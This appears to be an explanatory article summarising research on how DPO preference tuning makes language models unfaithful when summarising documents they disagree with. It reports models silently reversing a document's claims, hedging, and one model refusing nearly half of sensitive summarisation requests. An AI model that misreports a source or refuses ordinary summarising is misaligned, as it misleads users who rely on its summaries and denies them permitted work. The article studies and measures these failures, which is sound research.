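For Tülu 3 70B, DPO hardly changed faithfulness on agreeable documents (97.1% before, 96.7% after) but cut it from 92.9% to 65.5% on disagreeable ones. The type of error is also worrying. On the health, science and social-group documents, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim, which is clearly unfaithful, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedging, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims", is only arguably unfaithful, and it rose from just 2.3% to 4.9%.

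Models differ in how they fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest overall gap, 32.3 points, but on these sensitive documents it refused 46.6% of the time, which users can at least see, and reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases.

### What causes the gap

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data wrongly penalize faithful summaries of harmful documents. If judges reward harmless answers, such a summary may become the rejected text in a DPO pair. The model then learns that repeating a bad claim is penalized more than misreporting it, and generalizes this to other claims it classes as false.

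To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Tülu 3's data with and without the safety examples. Removing the safety examples narrowed the gap measured after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points on sensitive documents, but widened it from 20.8 to 25.0 points on facts and mathematics. Safety data therefore seem to contribute, but about four fifths of the gap on sensitive documents remained without them. SFT also contributed, accounting for 9.7 points of the overall 21.8-point gap in the run with all the data.

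A broader preference for true statements may explain more. The researchers built pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers from templates and scored them with Tülu 3's reward model. The faithful answer scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective questions and 78.6% on sensitive ones, but in only 23.1% when the document contradicted a known fact. A reward model that favors true statements will tend to penalize a faithful report of a false document. The evidence is mixed, however, because on sensitive documents the scores of faithful and unfaithful answers did not differ significantly when the researchers used real model outputs instead of templates. They also acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of DPO from that of the preference data, which might have the same effect under another training method.

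### A partial repair

If the preference data is causing the problem, better pairs should reduce it. The researchers reran only the DPO stage from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred text was a faithful summary of a disagreeable document. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model, and faithfulness on disagreeable documents was 86.7%, compared with 74.1%.

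This result is weaker than it looks. The SFT model had a gap of only 6.3 points with a slightly different prompt, so skipping DPO might have worked as well. The team also didn't measure whether retraining reduced the model's safety or capability, which DPO was supposed to improve.

Telling models to report only what the document says was less reliable. It raised Tülu 3 70B's faithfulness on disagreeable documents from 65.2% to 78.5%, but five of the fifteen models tested did worse with it. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim faithfully and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and Gemma's faithfulness on documents about social groups fell by 26.3 points.

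The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. The templates make false claims look as authoritative as possible, and one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, judged every output. It agreed closely with five human annotators, but that check covered only 100 examples from a single model. The team also tried 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, the seven models were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts, mostly by hedging. Silent reversal almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses. The posts had no matching versions that the models would agree with, so some of those errors may have nothing to do with disagreement.
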